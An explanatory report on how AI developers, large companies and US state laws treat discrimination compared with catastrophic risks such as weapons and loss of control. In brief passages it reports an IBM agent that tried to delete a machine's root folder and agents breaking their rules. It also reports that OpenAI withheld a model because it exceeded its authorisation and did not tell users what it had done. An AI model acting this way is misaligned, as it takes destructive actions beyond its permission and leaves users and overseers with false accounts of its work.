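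The *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises the frameworks of twelve developers. The table below shows how many of the twelve have each risk listed in that summary. It counts automated AI research, self-replication and misalignment as loss of control, and Cohere's entry on malware as cyber attacks.

| Risk | Frameworks that name it | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Biological, chemical or other CBRN weapons | 11 of 12 | All except Cohere |
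| Cyber attacks | 11 of 12 | All except Naver; Anthropic was still assessing this risk |
| Loss of control | 9 of 12 | All except Cohere, Meta and NVIDIA |
| Harmful manipulation | 3 of 12 | G42, Google and NVIDIA |
| Discrimination | 2 of 12 | Cohere and NVIDIA |

The gap between weapons and discrimination exists partly because developers wrote these documents to deal with catastrophic risks. A company that takes bias seriously may cover it in another policy. Microsoft, for example, has a separate Responsible AI Program that still applies to models its framework rates as low or medium risk. But if a framework leaves out discrimination, even severe unfairness in a model cannot trigger the framework's rules for holding back a release.

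NVIDIA and Cohere cover discrimination in their frameworks in different ways. NVIDIA gives each model a risk score from 1 to 5, and a model that scores 5 needs approval from an independent committee, such as the company's AI ethics committee. Cohere has one category for malicious use and another for harm in ordinary use, which includes output that leads to illegal discrimination. Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of harm in the context where someone uses the model, which suits a hiring tool better than testing the model alone.

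### How detailed the promises are

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored the frameworks of the same twelve companies. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 0% on a criterion it never mentioned and 100% if it met the highest possible standard. Phrases such as "we may consider" scored lower than firm commitments. Two researchers did the first scoring and two others reviewed it.

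The overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

Nine of the twelve companies monitor only two to four types of risk, and most do not explain what they leave out. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for giving reasons. Under the criteria OpenAI and Meta publish, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Biased hiring is plausible and measurable, but it existed long before AI and does its damage slowly, so it would probably not meet these criteria. This is a guess because, as Stelling and colleagues point out, neither company explains why the excluded risks do not qualify.

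Cohere says it excludes autonomous and self-replicating AI because research on whether such abilities will lead to real harm is still immature. NIST gave much the same reason for leaving speculative risks out of its profile.

xAI, which makes the Grok models, has only two categories: malicious use, which includes CBRN and cyber weapons, and loss of control. An employer who told Grok to reject older applicants would arguably fall under malicious use. A model that marked them down without being told to would fit neither category comfortably. xAI scored 16% overall. It did fairly well on describing how harm could come about (31%, second only to Meta), but its 5% for safeguards was the lowest of the twelve. A draft of its framework had included specific capability thresholds, which xAI removed from the final version. It also released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing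 evaluation results.

Stelling and colleagues' criteria favor catastrophic risks, as the frameworks do. The four types of risk they looked for were cyber attacks, CBRN, harmful manipulation and automated AI research, so a framework could cover them all without mentioning discrimination. They also measured whether a commitment exists, not whether it works. SaferAI had helped G42 write the framework that came third.

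Most of the frameworks list loss of control as a risk, but the team found that the safeguards against it were "vastly underdeveloped" and that companies usually described open research questions instead of measures they would take. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), a panel of reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development at specified danger thresholds.

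### What developers report about bias

When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card or model card describing its tests and safeguards. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scored 186 of these release reports on seven topics, along with 248 papers, leaderboards and other sources that came out later, mostly from outside researchers. Three of the topics concern unequal treatment or offensive output: bias and stereotypes, differences in performance between groups, and sensitive content such as hate speech. The others are environmental costs, privacy, financial costs and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

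The scores ran from 0 to 3. A developer that never mentioned bias got 0, and one that wrote only "we check for bias" got 1. A concrete result, such as a score on a named benchmark, got 2. A 3 required enough detail for readers to understand how the developer had run the test and what the result meant. The scale measures how well a developer reports its tests, not how fair the model is or how good the tests are.

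Developers averaged 0.77 when reporting on their own models, and outside evaluators averaged 2.64. The comparison is somewhat unfair to developers because Reuel and colleagues found the outside papers by searching for the seven topics, so almost every paper in the sample covered at least one of them. But they scored each release report on all seven, including topics its writers may never have meant to cover.

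The differences between developers are more informative. The next table shows average scores for seven companies and whether each company's safety framework mentions discrimination.

| Developer | Bias and stereotypes | Performance gaps between groups | Sensitive content | Discrimination in its framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.0 | 1.33 | 2.0 | No |
| Cohere | 1.83 | 2.0 | 1.67 | Yes |
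| Meta | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.75 | No |
| OpenAI | 1.47 | 1.18 | 1.29 | No |
| Anthropic | 1.22 | 0.67 | 1.33 | No |
| DeepSeek | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | No published framework |
| Mistral | 0.27 | 1.36 | 0.45 | No published framework |

Google reported most fully on bias, even though its framework doesn't include discrimination. Leaving a risk out of a framework is therefore poor evidence that a developer does no work on it. Cohere, whose framework includes discrimination, also scored well, but one company is too few to show that including a risk leads to fuller reporting.

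Reuel and colleagues conclude, from following individual companies, that reporting on bias has declined. Meta, for example, gave detailed evidence for its early Llama models but only vague mentions for its latest release in the sample. Their quarterly averages partly support this. The average score for bias, weighted by the number of models, was about 0.9 in 2022 and 2023. It fell to about 0.6 in 2024 and averaged about the same over the first three quarters of 2025, although it rose to 1.09 in the third quarter, when only 11 models came out.

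The study did not cover weapons. It excluded joint evaluations with bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute because these deal with subjects such as biosecurity. The low scores for bias therefore cannot show that developers report more fully on weapons, but they do show that developers could report more on bias.

### Benchmarks and outside grades

*Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index, reports that almost all leading developers publish results on capability benchmarks such as SWE-bench, which tests programming, but few publish results on responsible-AI benchmarks. AI News reports that most leading models had no published scores on fairness, security or human agency. Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model with results on more than two of the responsible-AI benchmarks in the index.

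An empty cell means the company published no score. It may have run the test and kept the result private, or it may have used its own test, which the index does not track. The gaps include security as well as fairness, so they are not evidence that developers neglect bias in particular.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on both present and future harms. In July 2026, a panel of reviewers graded them using nine indicators for current harms and four for existential safety, which concerns threats to humanity's survival.

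| Company | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | D |
| Meta | D- | F |
| Z.ai | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | C- | F |
| xAI | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

No company scored higher on existential safety than on current harms. On the US grade-point scale, where an A is 4 and an F is 0, the nine companies average about 1.3 for current harms and 0.4 for existential safety.

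These grades measure how close a company comes to what reviewers consider adequate, which depends on the difficulty of the problem as well as on effort. They therefore don't necessarily contradict the frameworks, which mostly cover catastrophic risks. A company could have more researchers working on loss of control than on bias and still fail, because nobody yet knows how to guarantee control of a much more capable system. The institute's standard for existential safety may also be especially demanding, since its stated goal is to reduce large-scale risks.

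### Why bias leads on Hugging Face

The strongest evidence that developers pay attention to bias comes from *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025), a study of 461,181 model cards on Hugging Face, whose users range from major companies to individual developers. The researchers used a language model to pick out and classify the risks that the cards mention, and checked samples by hand. Over 44% of the risks mentioned fell under discrimination and toxicity.

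That category covers more than algorithmic bias. Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation made up 24% of all mentions, toxic content 12% and unequal performance across groups 8%. The share also depends on the classification scheme. Another widely used scheme has no category for technical failures. Under that scheme, representation and toxicity made up over 62%, because they included the risks that didn't fit elsewhere.

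The number of cards makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Only 64,116 had a section on risk, and about 85% of those sections contained nothing substantive, usually because the developer had left the standard template unfilled. The remaining 9,668 cards contained 37,401 mentions of risk. Many of these were copies, because people who adapt an existing model often reuse its card. A sentence about bias that one company wrote for a popular model can therefore be counted many times. Rao and colleagues kept the duplicates because their two comparison databases also contain repeats.

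They compared the cards with 869 cases in the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm from AI:

| Type of risk | Share of developers' mentions | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Over 44% | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | Over 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |

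Developers mentioned discrimination more often than its share of incidents would suggest, and malicious use much less often. This does not show that they worry too much about bias, because journalists report scams with identifiable victims more easily than a small disadvantage spread over thousands of job applicants, who may never learn about it. The database also cannot record a catastrophe that has not happened. Risks from AI pursuing its own goals made up less than 1% of both the mentions and the incidents.

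Several factors could explain why these developers' priorities look so different from those of the frontier laboratories. Rao and colleagues took their snapshot in July 2024, and most models on Hugging Face are far less capable than those the frontier frameworks cover. Someone who adapts a small model to sort customer emails has no reason to test whether it can help build a weapon, but the model may well work worse in some dialects. Model cards also describe a model's limitations, whereas the frameworks set rules for severe risks. These explanations are inferences, because Rao and colleagues did not compare their developers with the laboratories.

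Bias has also long been part of safety work on well-known chatbots. *Brainrot* (2026), a review of what the AI industry and technical researchers prioritise, found that discrimination and hate speech had always been a primary safety consideration in generative AI. The review did not assess whether their measures work.

### What large companies acknowledge

Businesses that use AI have their own reasons to care about these risks. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined what 200 of the world's largest listed companies say publicly about the same 24 risks as in the team's expert survey. The sample included the 100 largest companies by market value and a random 100 from the next 900. The team read 539 documents, including an annual report for each company and any other documents about AI risk or governance. They counted a company as having "acknowledged" a risk if it publicly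 recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it did nothing about it.

Among the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none of the 24 risks. The team estimates that 62% of the largest thousand acknowledge none. The next table shows results by AI role for companies in the top 100, some of which have more than one role.

| Risk | Developers of general-purpose AI (13) | Companies that deploy AI (96) |
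|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 85% | 43% |
| Misalignment | 15% | 2% |

Of the deploying companies, 34% acknowledged weapons and cyberattacks. This figure is weak evidence of concern about biological weapons, because almost any bank or retailer has reason to mention cyberattacks. Only four of the 100 companies acknowledged dangerous capabilities.

The developers in this sample include Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek, because only publicly traded companies were eligible. So the 85% and 15% do not describe the whole frontier industry. Being counted also takes much less than publishing a safety framework, since one sentence about fairness in an annual report counts as much as a detailed testing programme. A developer that writes about automated AI research, as several do in their frameworks, might be counted under dangerous capabilities instead of misalignment.

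The results come from documents, and a company may manage a risk without mentioning it, or mention a risk and do nothing about it. The team emailed 178 companies to ask for corrections or missing documents, but only 16 responded. Seventy-one of the 100 largest companies described at least one safeguard, but they rarely said which risk it was for.

Saeri and colleagues then compared the acknowledgements with the judgements from their expert survey. Companies were no more likely to mention the risks that experts considered most severe (correlation -0.16, 95% confidence interval -0.54 to 0.28) or the risks that experts thought companies in their role should address. They mentioned risks more often when their own sector was vulnerable to them. In sectors that experts rated extremely vulnerable to discrimination, 59% of the top 100 acknowledged it, compared with 31% in moderately vulnerable sectors.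 This suggests that companies talk about the risks that affect their own business, though even in extremely vulnerable sectors they left most risks out.

### What the Hiroshima reports add

The OECD form for the G7's Hiroshima code has questions about bias but not about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, so it is hard to tell from the completed forms which of the two a company works on more. Saeri and colleagues also say that reviewers found the first round of responses too general and inconsistent to compare or verify.

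Version 2.0, released in May 2026, replaces open-ended questions with structured ones and has separate questions for model developers, application providers and deployers. It also asks about AI agents and systemic risks, and invites companies to describe situations in which their systems could pose an intolerable risk. It still does not ask which risks a company faces or which safeguard addresses which risk, so a company could describe its whole process for managing risk without naming a specific risk.

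### Why nobody has a direct comparison

There is no count of bias, CBRN and loss-of-control tests that covers the same system cards and uses the same rule for all three. Reuel and colleagues left out biosecurity, and Stelling and colleagues chose not to score system cards, partly because the cards vary in depth even between models from one company.

Which risk developers work on most depends heavily on how the work is counted. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 pairs of CVs through a model to check for bias, and also pays for one uplift study on weapons, in which volunteers spend several weeks on laboratory tasks. The developer did far more work on bias if the count is of prompts, but probably more on weapons if it is of staff time or money. Counting pages in its reports would mostly measure how much explanation each test needs.

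Stelling, Reuel, Rao and Saeri and their colleagues all worked from public documents, and none of the four teams measured the money or staff time that a developer gives to each risk either. Budgets would also be hard to divide by risk, since one filter may block both racist jokes and instructions for making a poison. Frontier developers may spend more on CBRN than on bias, as their frameworks would suggest, but these studies cannot confirm it.

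### Possible explanations

Customers probably influence what developers test and report. Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that develop models, and one said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." Another said that business customers worry about toxic output because it damages their reputation, but associate bias less with such damage. This fits the finding that developers report on sensitive content more consistently than on any of the other six topics. The interviews are direct evidence of motives, but the sample was small and they were not about weapons.

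The same quotation supports regulation as an explanation. In the EU, signatories to the code of practice must assess CBRN risks but can leave out discrimination. California requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it, so a developer that adds discrimination to its framework gives the state another commitment to enforce. These rules cannot explain the original choice of risks, because the Seoul commitments came first. More likely, they help keep the existing list in place.

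One interviewee also said that bias was "not a priority right now" and that the company played it down because of the political climate. The interviews took place in September 2025, two months after the White House told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework. The timing fits that explanation, but politics in 2025 cannot have caused the decline in Reuel and colleagues' averages for bias, which had already fallen in 2024.

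Ease of measurement explains at most part of which risks developers work on. It might explain why so many Hugging Face developers mention bias, since they can test a small model cheaply, and Cohere said it left out autonomous AI because the methods were immature. But it would also lead us to expect frontier frameworks to cover bias more often than weapons. Instead, nearly all of them cover weapons, even though that danger is much harder to measure than a gap between two groups of job applicants. One interviewee also disagreed that bias is easy to measure, saying it depended so much on context that no suitable tests existed. Both views can be right, because comparing paired CVs is easy but doesn't show how the model will treat people in a thousand different products.

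Liability is a plausible explanation but has the least evidence. A published test showing that a model ranks women lower could help a rejected applicant sue, but it is not obvious who could sue over a test showing that a model explains some laboratory steps. Reuel and colleagues found reporting weakest where bad results could bring reputational or regulatory trouble, but they did not examine lawsuits. They recommend safe harbours, rules that would protect developers who report problems in good faith. Adopting these rules would also test the liability explanation, because if fear of lawsuits keeps bias results private, protected developers should publish more of them.

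## Who inside a company handles each kind of risk?

The people who carry out a combined framework often work in different parts of a company. Responsible-AI teams usually deal with fairness, privacy and a product's effects on its users. Trust-and-safety teams deal with abusive content and customers who break the rules. Frontier-safety or preparedness teams test whether the most capable models could help with CBRN weapons or cyber attacks, and look for signs that people could lose control of the models.

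### Microsoft's two routes to release

All of Microsoft's AI products must follow the company's internal rules, the Responsible AI Standard. Microsoft's most capable models also go through a separate process for severe risks.

According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), the Office of Responsible AI helps run a review called Sensitive Uses. A product needs this review if people could foreseeably use or misuse it in a way that:

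- has a major effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities;
- causes significant physical or psychological injury;
- restricts or undermines human rights.

A hiring tool would almost certainly qualify for review because it affects people's opportunities. Microsoft handled more than 450 of these reviews between July 2025 and June 2026, and assessed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features. These counts do not show how many reviews changed or stopped a product.

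Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) describes the company's process for severe risks, which covers CBRN weapons, cyber attacks, advanced autonomy, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The company runs general benchmarks as an early warning, then looks more closely at any model with frontier abilities and rates each dangerous capability low, medium, high or critical. A model rated high or critical needs safeguards that bring it down to medium or low before release. The Executive Officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision. Microsoft has not yet set thresholds for loss of control or manipulation.

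Microsoft handles bias differently. It gives bias as an example of a risk that depends on where and how people use a model, and expects whoever builds the model into a product to do further testing. Finding bias in a hiring tool therefore depends on someone reviewing the tool itself. Microsoft's Sensitive Uses team should see the tool if Microsoft builds it, but a customer who builds one alone probably has to find the bias.

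The same leaders oversee both routes. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, lead a Responsible AI Council that brings together vice presidents from across the business and holds quarterly oversight meetings. The Chief Responsible AI Officer, Natasha Crampton, also reviews any change to the frontier framework before Microsoft adopts it.

### OpenAI's focus on severe risks

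OpenAI's published rules on who can approve a release focus on severe risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is also the public summary of OpenAI's safety framework under the EU code, covers only the code's four mandatory risks. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, in a single incident. Biased hiring could cost women $1 billion in pay over several years without causing any such incident.

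OpenAI describes the decision process in a separate policy, the *Preparedness Framework*. A Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from several parts of the company, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. The committee can also delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved, according to an update on OpenAI's voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2025).

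The list of people who may propose changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework* includes executive leadership and the heads of safety systems, preparedness, security, compliance and law, but no one responsible for fairness or ethics. OpenAI may well test for bias elsewhere, but these documents don't assign anyone to bring a bias result to the Safety Advisory Group.

### Closures and mergers since 2023

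Responsible-AI teams were early targets for cuts. In March 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI. That November, The Information reported that Meta had split up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to generative AI work. Both companies said they remained committed to responsible AI.

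Teams working on catastrophic risk have been no more stable. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework made the Preparedness team responsible for research, tests, forecasts and regular reports to the Safety Advisory Group. The team was also supposed to collect recommendations from other groups, including Superalignment, which worked on controlling AI much more capable than people. In 2024, after Superalignment's two leaders left, OpenAI dissolved the group and spread its work around the company (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*).

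The changes came faster in 2026. OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team early in the year. In July its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, announced his departure, and Stan reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026) that the company was merging safety and research under a new vice president. In August its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, reportedly its only dedicated ethicist, left after less than a year.

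What happened to OpenAI's Preparedness team is in dispute. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July and assigned subjects such as biology and cyber security to senior staff in existing teams. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, OpenAI linked the cuts to its preparations to go public. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, wrote that no single team now had a complete view of the risks.

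OpenAI denied disbanding the team. It said its research leaders for cyber security, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. As Constantin noted in an update, nobody disputes that OpenAI has divided the work by subject.

On either account, Jain can still compare a biological risk with a cyber risk, but a team that studied severe risks together full time could do more of that work than one executive with many other duties. Neither account helps with comparing bias and weapons, because bias was not among the three areas OpenAI named.

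In late September OpenAI decided not to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain told CBS News that the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done. Jain also said there was a trade-off, because a model that stops at every obstacle becomes lazy. OpenAI was therefore weighing safety against usefulness, not one kind of harm against another. The decision shows safety results can stop a release at OpenAI even after the reorganisation, though it is unclear from Jain's statement who made the final decision.

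### How one framework passes through a company

Suppose Microsoft applied NIST's twelve-risk profile to a new model and the products built on it. Microsoft does not publish a list of who would complete each part, but its documents suggest something like this:

| Risk in NIST's profile | Where Microsoft mainly handles it |
|---|---|
| CBRN | Capability tests under the frontier framework, then a decision by Executive Officers or their delegates |
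| Harmful bias | Tests under the Responsible AI Standard, Sensitive Uses reviews, and guidance for customers |
| Human-AI configuration | A Sensitive Interactions Policy, meant to stop users from becoming emotionally entangled with a chatbot |
| Information security | Company-wide security engineering rules and the AI Red Team |
| Information integrity | Watermarks and records of where content came from |
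| Obscene or abusive content | Filters on training data, users' requests and the model's output |

A product team at Microsoft first answers a few factual questions about its product, and an internal tool then sends the team the requirements that apply. The team identifies the main risks, tests for them and adds safeguards. The company's central AI Red Team attacks products that are new or could have a high impact. For biological, chemical and cyber weapons, Microsoft also brings in outside firms and government institutes with the right expertise. Before release, reviewers check that the product team has dealt with the risks it found.

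The product team's first choice of risks therefore matters a lot. For its MAI-Image models, which generate pictures from text, Microsoft reports that the developers chose explicit violence, nudity and child safety as the key risks. They did not choose skewed pictures of professionals, NIST's main example of bias. Microsoft's internal benchmarks do cover "fair representation of people", so someone may have tested the models for bias. But the case study describes five rounds of safety testing and gives no result on bias.

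The person who compares the different kinds of risk is harder to find. Microsoft has a shared severity scale for AI security flaws and harmful content, which helps staff decide which reported problems to fix first. For frontier models, the executives receive a rating for each dangerous capability and an argument that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Microsoft also promises to bring a model's "overall risk to an appropriate level", but the framework does not explain how to combine a critical rating for one risk with a poor fairness score.

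At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group could compare the four severe risks with each other, but it would have little reason to compare them with bias, because its framework doesn't cover bias.

### What 35 IBM developers put first

Most people who build AI products do not work on a safety team. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers, each from a different product team, who build AI agents for uses such as customer support. IBM had an AI Ethics Board and company-wide AI governance tools, but the researchers did not assess how well these covered the risks of agents.

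Before the interview, each developer chose the three principles that worried them most for their product from a list of eight, which included fairness, privacy and safety. They also rated how relevant particular risks were. In the interview, which lasted about an hour, they ranked five of the risks they had marked as relevant and explained the order. They then drew a diagram of one risk their team had tried to reduce, showing its causes, its consequences and the controls on each side.

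Lee and colleagues grouped the developers' concerns into ten risks, none of which is discrimination or weapons. The most common worry was inaccuracy, which 19 of the 35 developers raised, because an agent's small mistakes add up over a long task. Sixteen worried about actions nobody could explain or trace, and 14 about leaks of personal data or trade secrets.

Some of the concerns look like small-scale loss of control. Eight developers worried about agents breaking their rules, and IBM's security staff flagged one agent for trying to find and delete a computer's root folder, which holds everything else on the machine. The developers cared about rule-breaking because an agent that ignores its instructions is a bad product.

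Developers gave several reasons for ranking a risk high and for not dealing with it. One person could give more than one:

| Effect | Reason | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Raised a risk's priority | It would make the agent worse at its task | 14 |
| | It would put users off | 13 |
| | It could cause serious failures after launch | 12 |
| | It could break the law | 11 |
| | It affected clients or current business goals | 9 |
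| Held back the work | Engineering cost | 22 |
| | Another team owned the problem | 15 |
| | Safeguards would make the agent less useful | 12 |
| | Other business priorities | 10 |
| | Lack of time | 9 |

Developers also gave priority to risks they did not yet know how to fix, even though a lack of good tests is a common reason for leaving a risk out of a framework. They had to ship a product that worked, so unsolved problems worried them.

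They felt most able to act by restricting the agent. Fifteen limited what it could say or do, often by giving it a fixed sequence of steps, and seven required a person to approve some of its actions. Others checked the agent's work with a second AI model. But 17 worried that their controls were unreliable, partly because the checking model can also make mistakes.

The finding on ownership matters most for a combined framework. One developer called regulatory concerns "not really my concern" and left them to the organisation. Another depended on a tool with a security flaw that the team behind it did not consider a priority. If developers in the same company can disagree about who should fix a known flaw in one tool, a bias that starts in the model and does harm in the product could end up with no one responsible for it.

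Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one company and chose people who already had experience with AI risks. Other developers might be less aware of those risks. IBM's product teams also build on existing models, so the interviews don't show how a frontier laboratory divides its weapons testing. The developers were describing their own work and may have made it sound more careful than it was.

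Lee and colleagues cite earlier research with similar findings. A 2024 study of privacy work, also with Lee as first author, found that AI practitioners were unsure which governance frameworks applied to them and struggled to fit the frameworks into their daily work. Orr and Davis (2020) and Rakova and colleagues (2021) found that practitioners often spread ethical responsibility so widely that nobody is clearly accountable. None of this research tested whether a combined framework makes ownership clearer than separate ones.

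### Specialists or a joint review?

Companies have good reason to keep separate specialists, because few people could test well for both weapons risks and bias. Testing whether a model could help someone grow a pathogen takes biologists, and OpenAI notes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons risks without access to classified information. Testing a hiring tool for bias takes people who know employment law and can talk to job applicants.

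Specialists who work inside research teams, next to a model's developers, can catch problems before the main design decisions are final. But Tom's Guide points out that an independent team can act as a counterweight to people whose job is to make the model more capable. In its July merger, OpenAI gave up some of that independence for earlier access.

Specialists working separately can also cause problems for each other. A weapons team might add a filter that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless biology questions in English and 4% in Welsh. The team might be satisfied because the filter stops the dangerous requests, but a fairness specialist would notice that it wrongly refuses students asking in Welsh four times as often as those asking in English. Microsoft made a related choice when it tightened the child-safety filter for its image models and accepted that the filter would also block some harmless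 pictures. That was reasonable, but a team looking only at child safety might not check whose harmless pictures it was blocking.

A joint review gives someone the chance to notice trade-offs between risks. When Microsoft reviewed Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and manage calendars, its Sensitive Uses team worked with its AI Red Team. The product asks for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already given permission. It also refuses to profile people by protected characteristics or judge an individual employee's performance. These safeguards address both runaway actions and discrimination, but they are weak evidence about trade-offs because Microsoft didn't have to choose between them.

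A joint body's members and powers determine what it can do. The Safety Advisory Group has members from several departments, but it deals with severe risk and can only make recommendations. Microsoft's council covers both kinds of risk, and its members are senior enough to move money between them. However, its oversight meetings are quarterly, while the company assesses about ten generative AI products and features every working day, so most decisions about which risk comes first must happen in product teams.

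Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The same objection applies to bias, where the people harmed, such as rejected job applicants, have no seat on any of these bodies.

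## What happens when lawmakers write separate laws instead?

US state legislatures have separated bias and weapons risks more completely than Microsoft, whose fairness reviewers and weapons-risk testers follow different rules but answer to the same executives. Colorado and Illinois have laws on automated decisions about people, aimed mainly at discrimination. California, New York and Illinois have laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models. Texas is an exception, with one act that covers discrimination and several other harms.

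### Colorado's two attempts

In May 2024 Colorado passed a law requiring companies to use reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable algorithmic discrimination. The official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists separate duties for developers and for deployers, the companies that use a system, such as employers. A developer had to give its customers the information they needed to assess the system. A deployer had to run a risk-management programme, complete an impact assessment, check the system for discrimination every year, and report any it found to the attorney general within 90 days.

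None of this took effect. Industry and Governor Jared Polis, who had signed the law, objected that it went too far, according to Mondaq's *What To Know About Colorado's Repeal And Replacement Of Its Landmark AI*. In August 2025 lawmakers moved the start date from February to June 2026. xAI then sued, and the US Justice Department joined on its side. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) describes their arguments. xAI argued that the law was too vague and violated free speech by requiring outputs that fit Colorado's views. The Justice Department argued that a duty to reduce algorithmic discrimination itself violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, presumably because a company might have to treat people differently by race or sex to even out the results.

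Colorado replaced the law before any court ruled on it. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both versions, called the first "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). According to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), the replacement has no mandatory risk programmes, impact assessments or duty of reasonable care.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* leaves mostly rights for individuals. For example, an employer that uses software to rank job applicants must tell them so beforehand. If the software ranks a woman too low to be interviewed, the employer must, within 30 days of rejecting her, describe the part the tool played and explain how she can correct wrong data or ask a trained person to reconsider. The employer has to offer that review only where it is "commercially reasonable".

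A woman rejected by a hiring tool would not learn how other women fared. If the tool shortlists 27% of women and 30% of equally qualified men, the gap shows up only across thousands of applications, and the employer no longer has a duty under Colorado's AI law to look for it. She can still sue under the state's existing discrimination law. The new act divides fault between the tool's developer and the employer, and voids contract terms that would shift one's liability to the other. Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing And Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) argues that these rules may lead companies to keep the programmes that the legislature stopped requiring. That is plausible for a large company with lawyers, but a small employer may not know that its tool has such a gap.

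Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030, he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post.

By early December 2026, it was uncertain whether anyone could enforce Colorado's act when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The attorney general's office adopted its rules on 19 November. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI has 28 days from adoption, until 17 December, to ask for an injunction. A court order bars the attorney general from enforcing the act until 14 days after the court rules on that request.

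### Illinois amends its civil-rights law

Illinois took a simpler approach in 2024 with HB 3773, which amended the state's Human Rights Act. Employers may not use AI that discriminates, even unintentionally, against workers or applicants on the basis of a protected characteristic. They may not use postcodes as a stand-in for one, and they must tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion or dismissal. The law does not require employers to write a risk programme. Workers can complain to the state's human-rights agency and then sue, as with other discrimination.

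The amendment took effect on 1 January 2026, as planned. It uses a legal process that employers already know, which may be one reason it met less resistance than Colorado's law.

### The frontier laws

California's governor vetoed a strict frontier-safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires companies to publish what they do. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new frontier model, and tell the state's emergency-services office about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

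California's SB 53 covers weapons and loss of control in one statute but leaves out bias. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

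New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 1 January 2027, also became milder before it was final. The legislature had approved fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the governor negotiated these down to $1 million and $3 million. The final text closely follows California's, though it gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. In July 2026 Illinois enacted its own frontier-safety law, SB 315, so the state now has one statute of each kind.

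| Law | Companies covered | What triggers a duty | Harm | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Those that sell or use automated decision tools in the state | A tool materially influences a decision about education, work, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential public services | A person is refused something important or offered much worse terms | Up to $20,000 per violation |
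| Illinois HB 3773 | Employers | Using AI in decisions about workers or applicants | Discrimination, intended or not | Remedies under the Human Rights Act, such as compensation |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, mainly those with revenue over $500 million | Training or releasing such a model, or a serious incident | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Up to $1 million per violation |
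| New York RAISE Act | Largely the same as California | Largely the same, with faster reports | Largely the same | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

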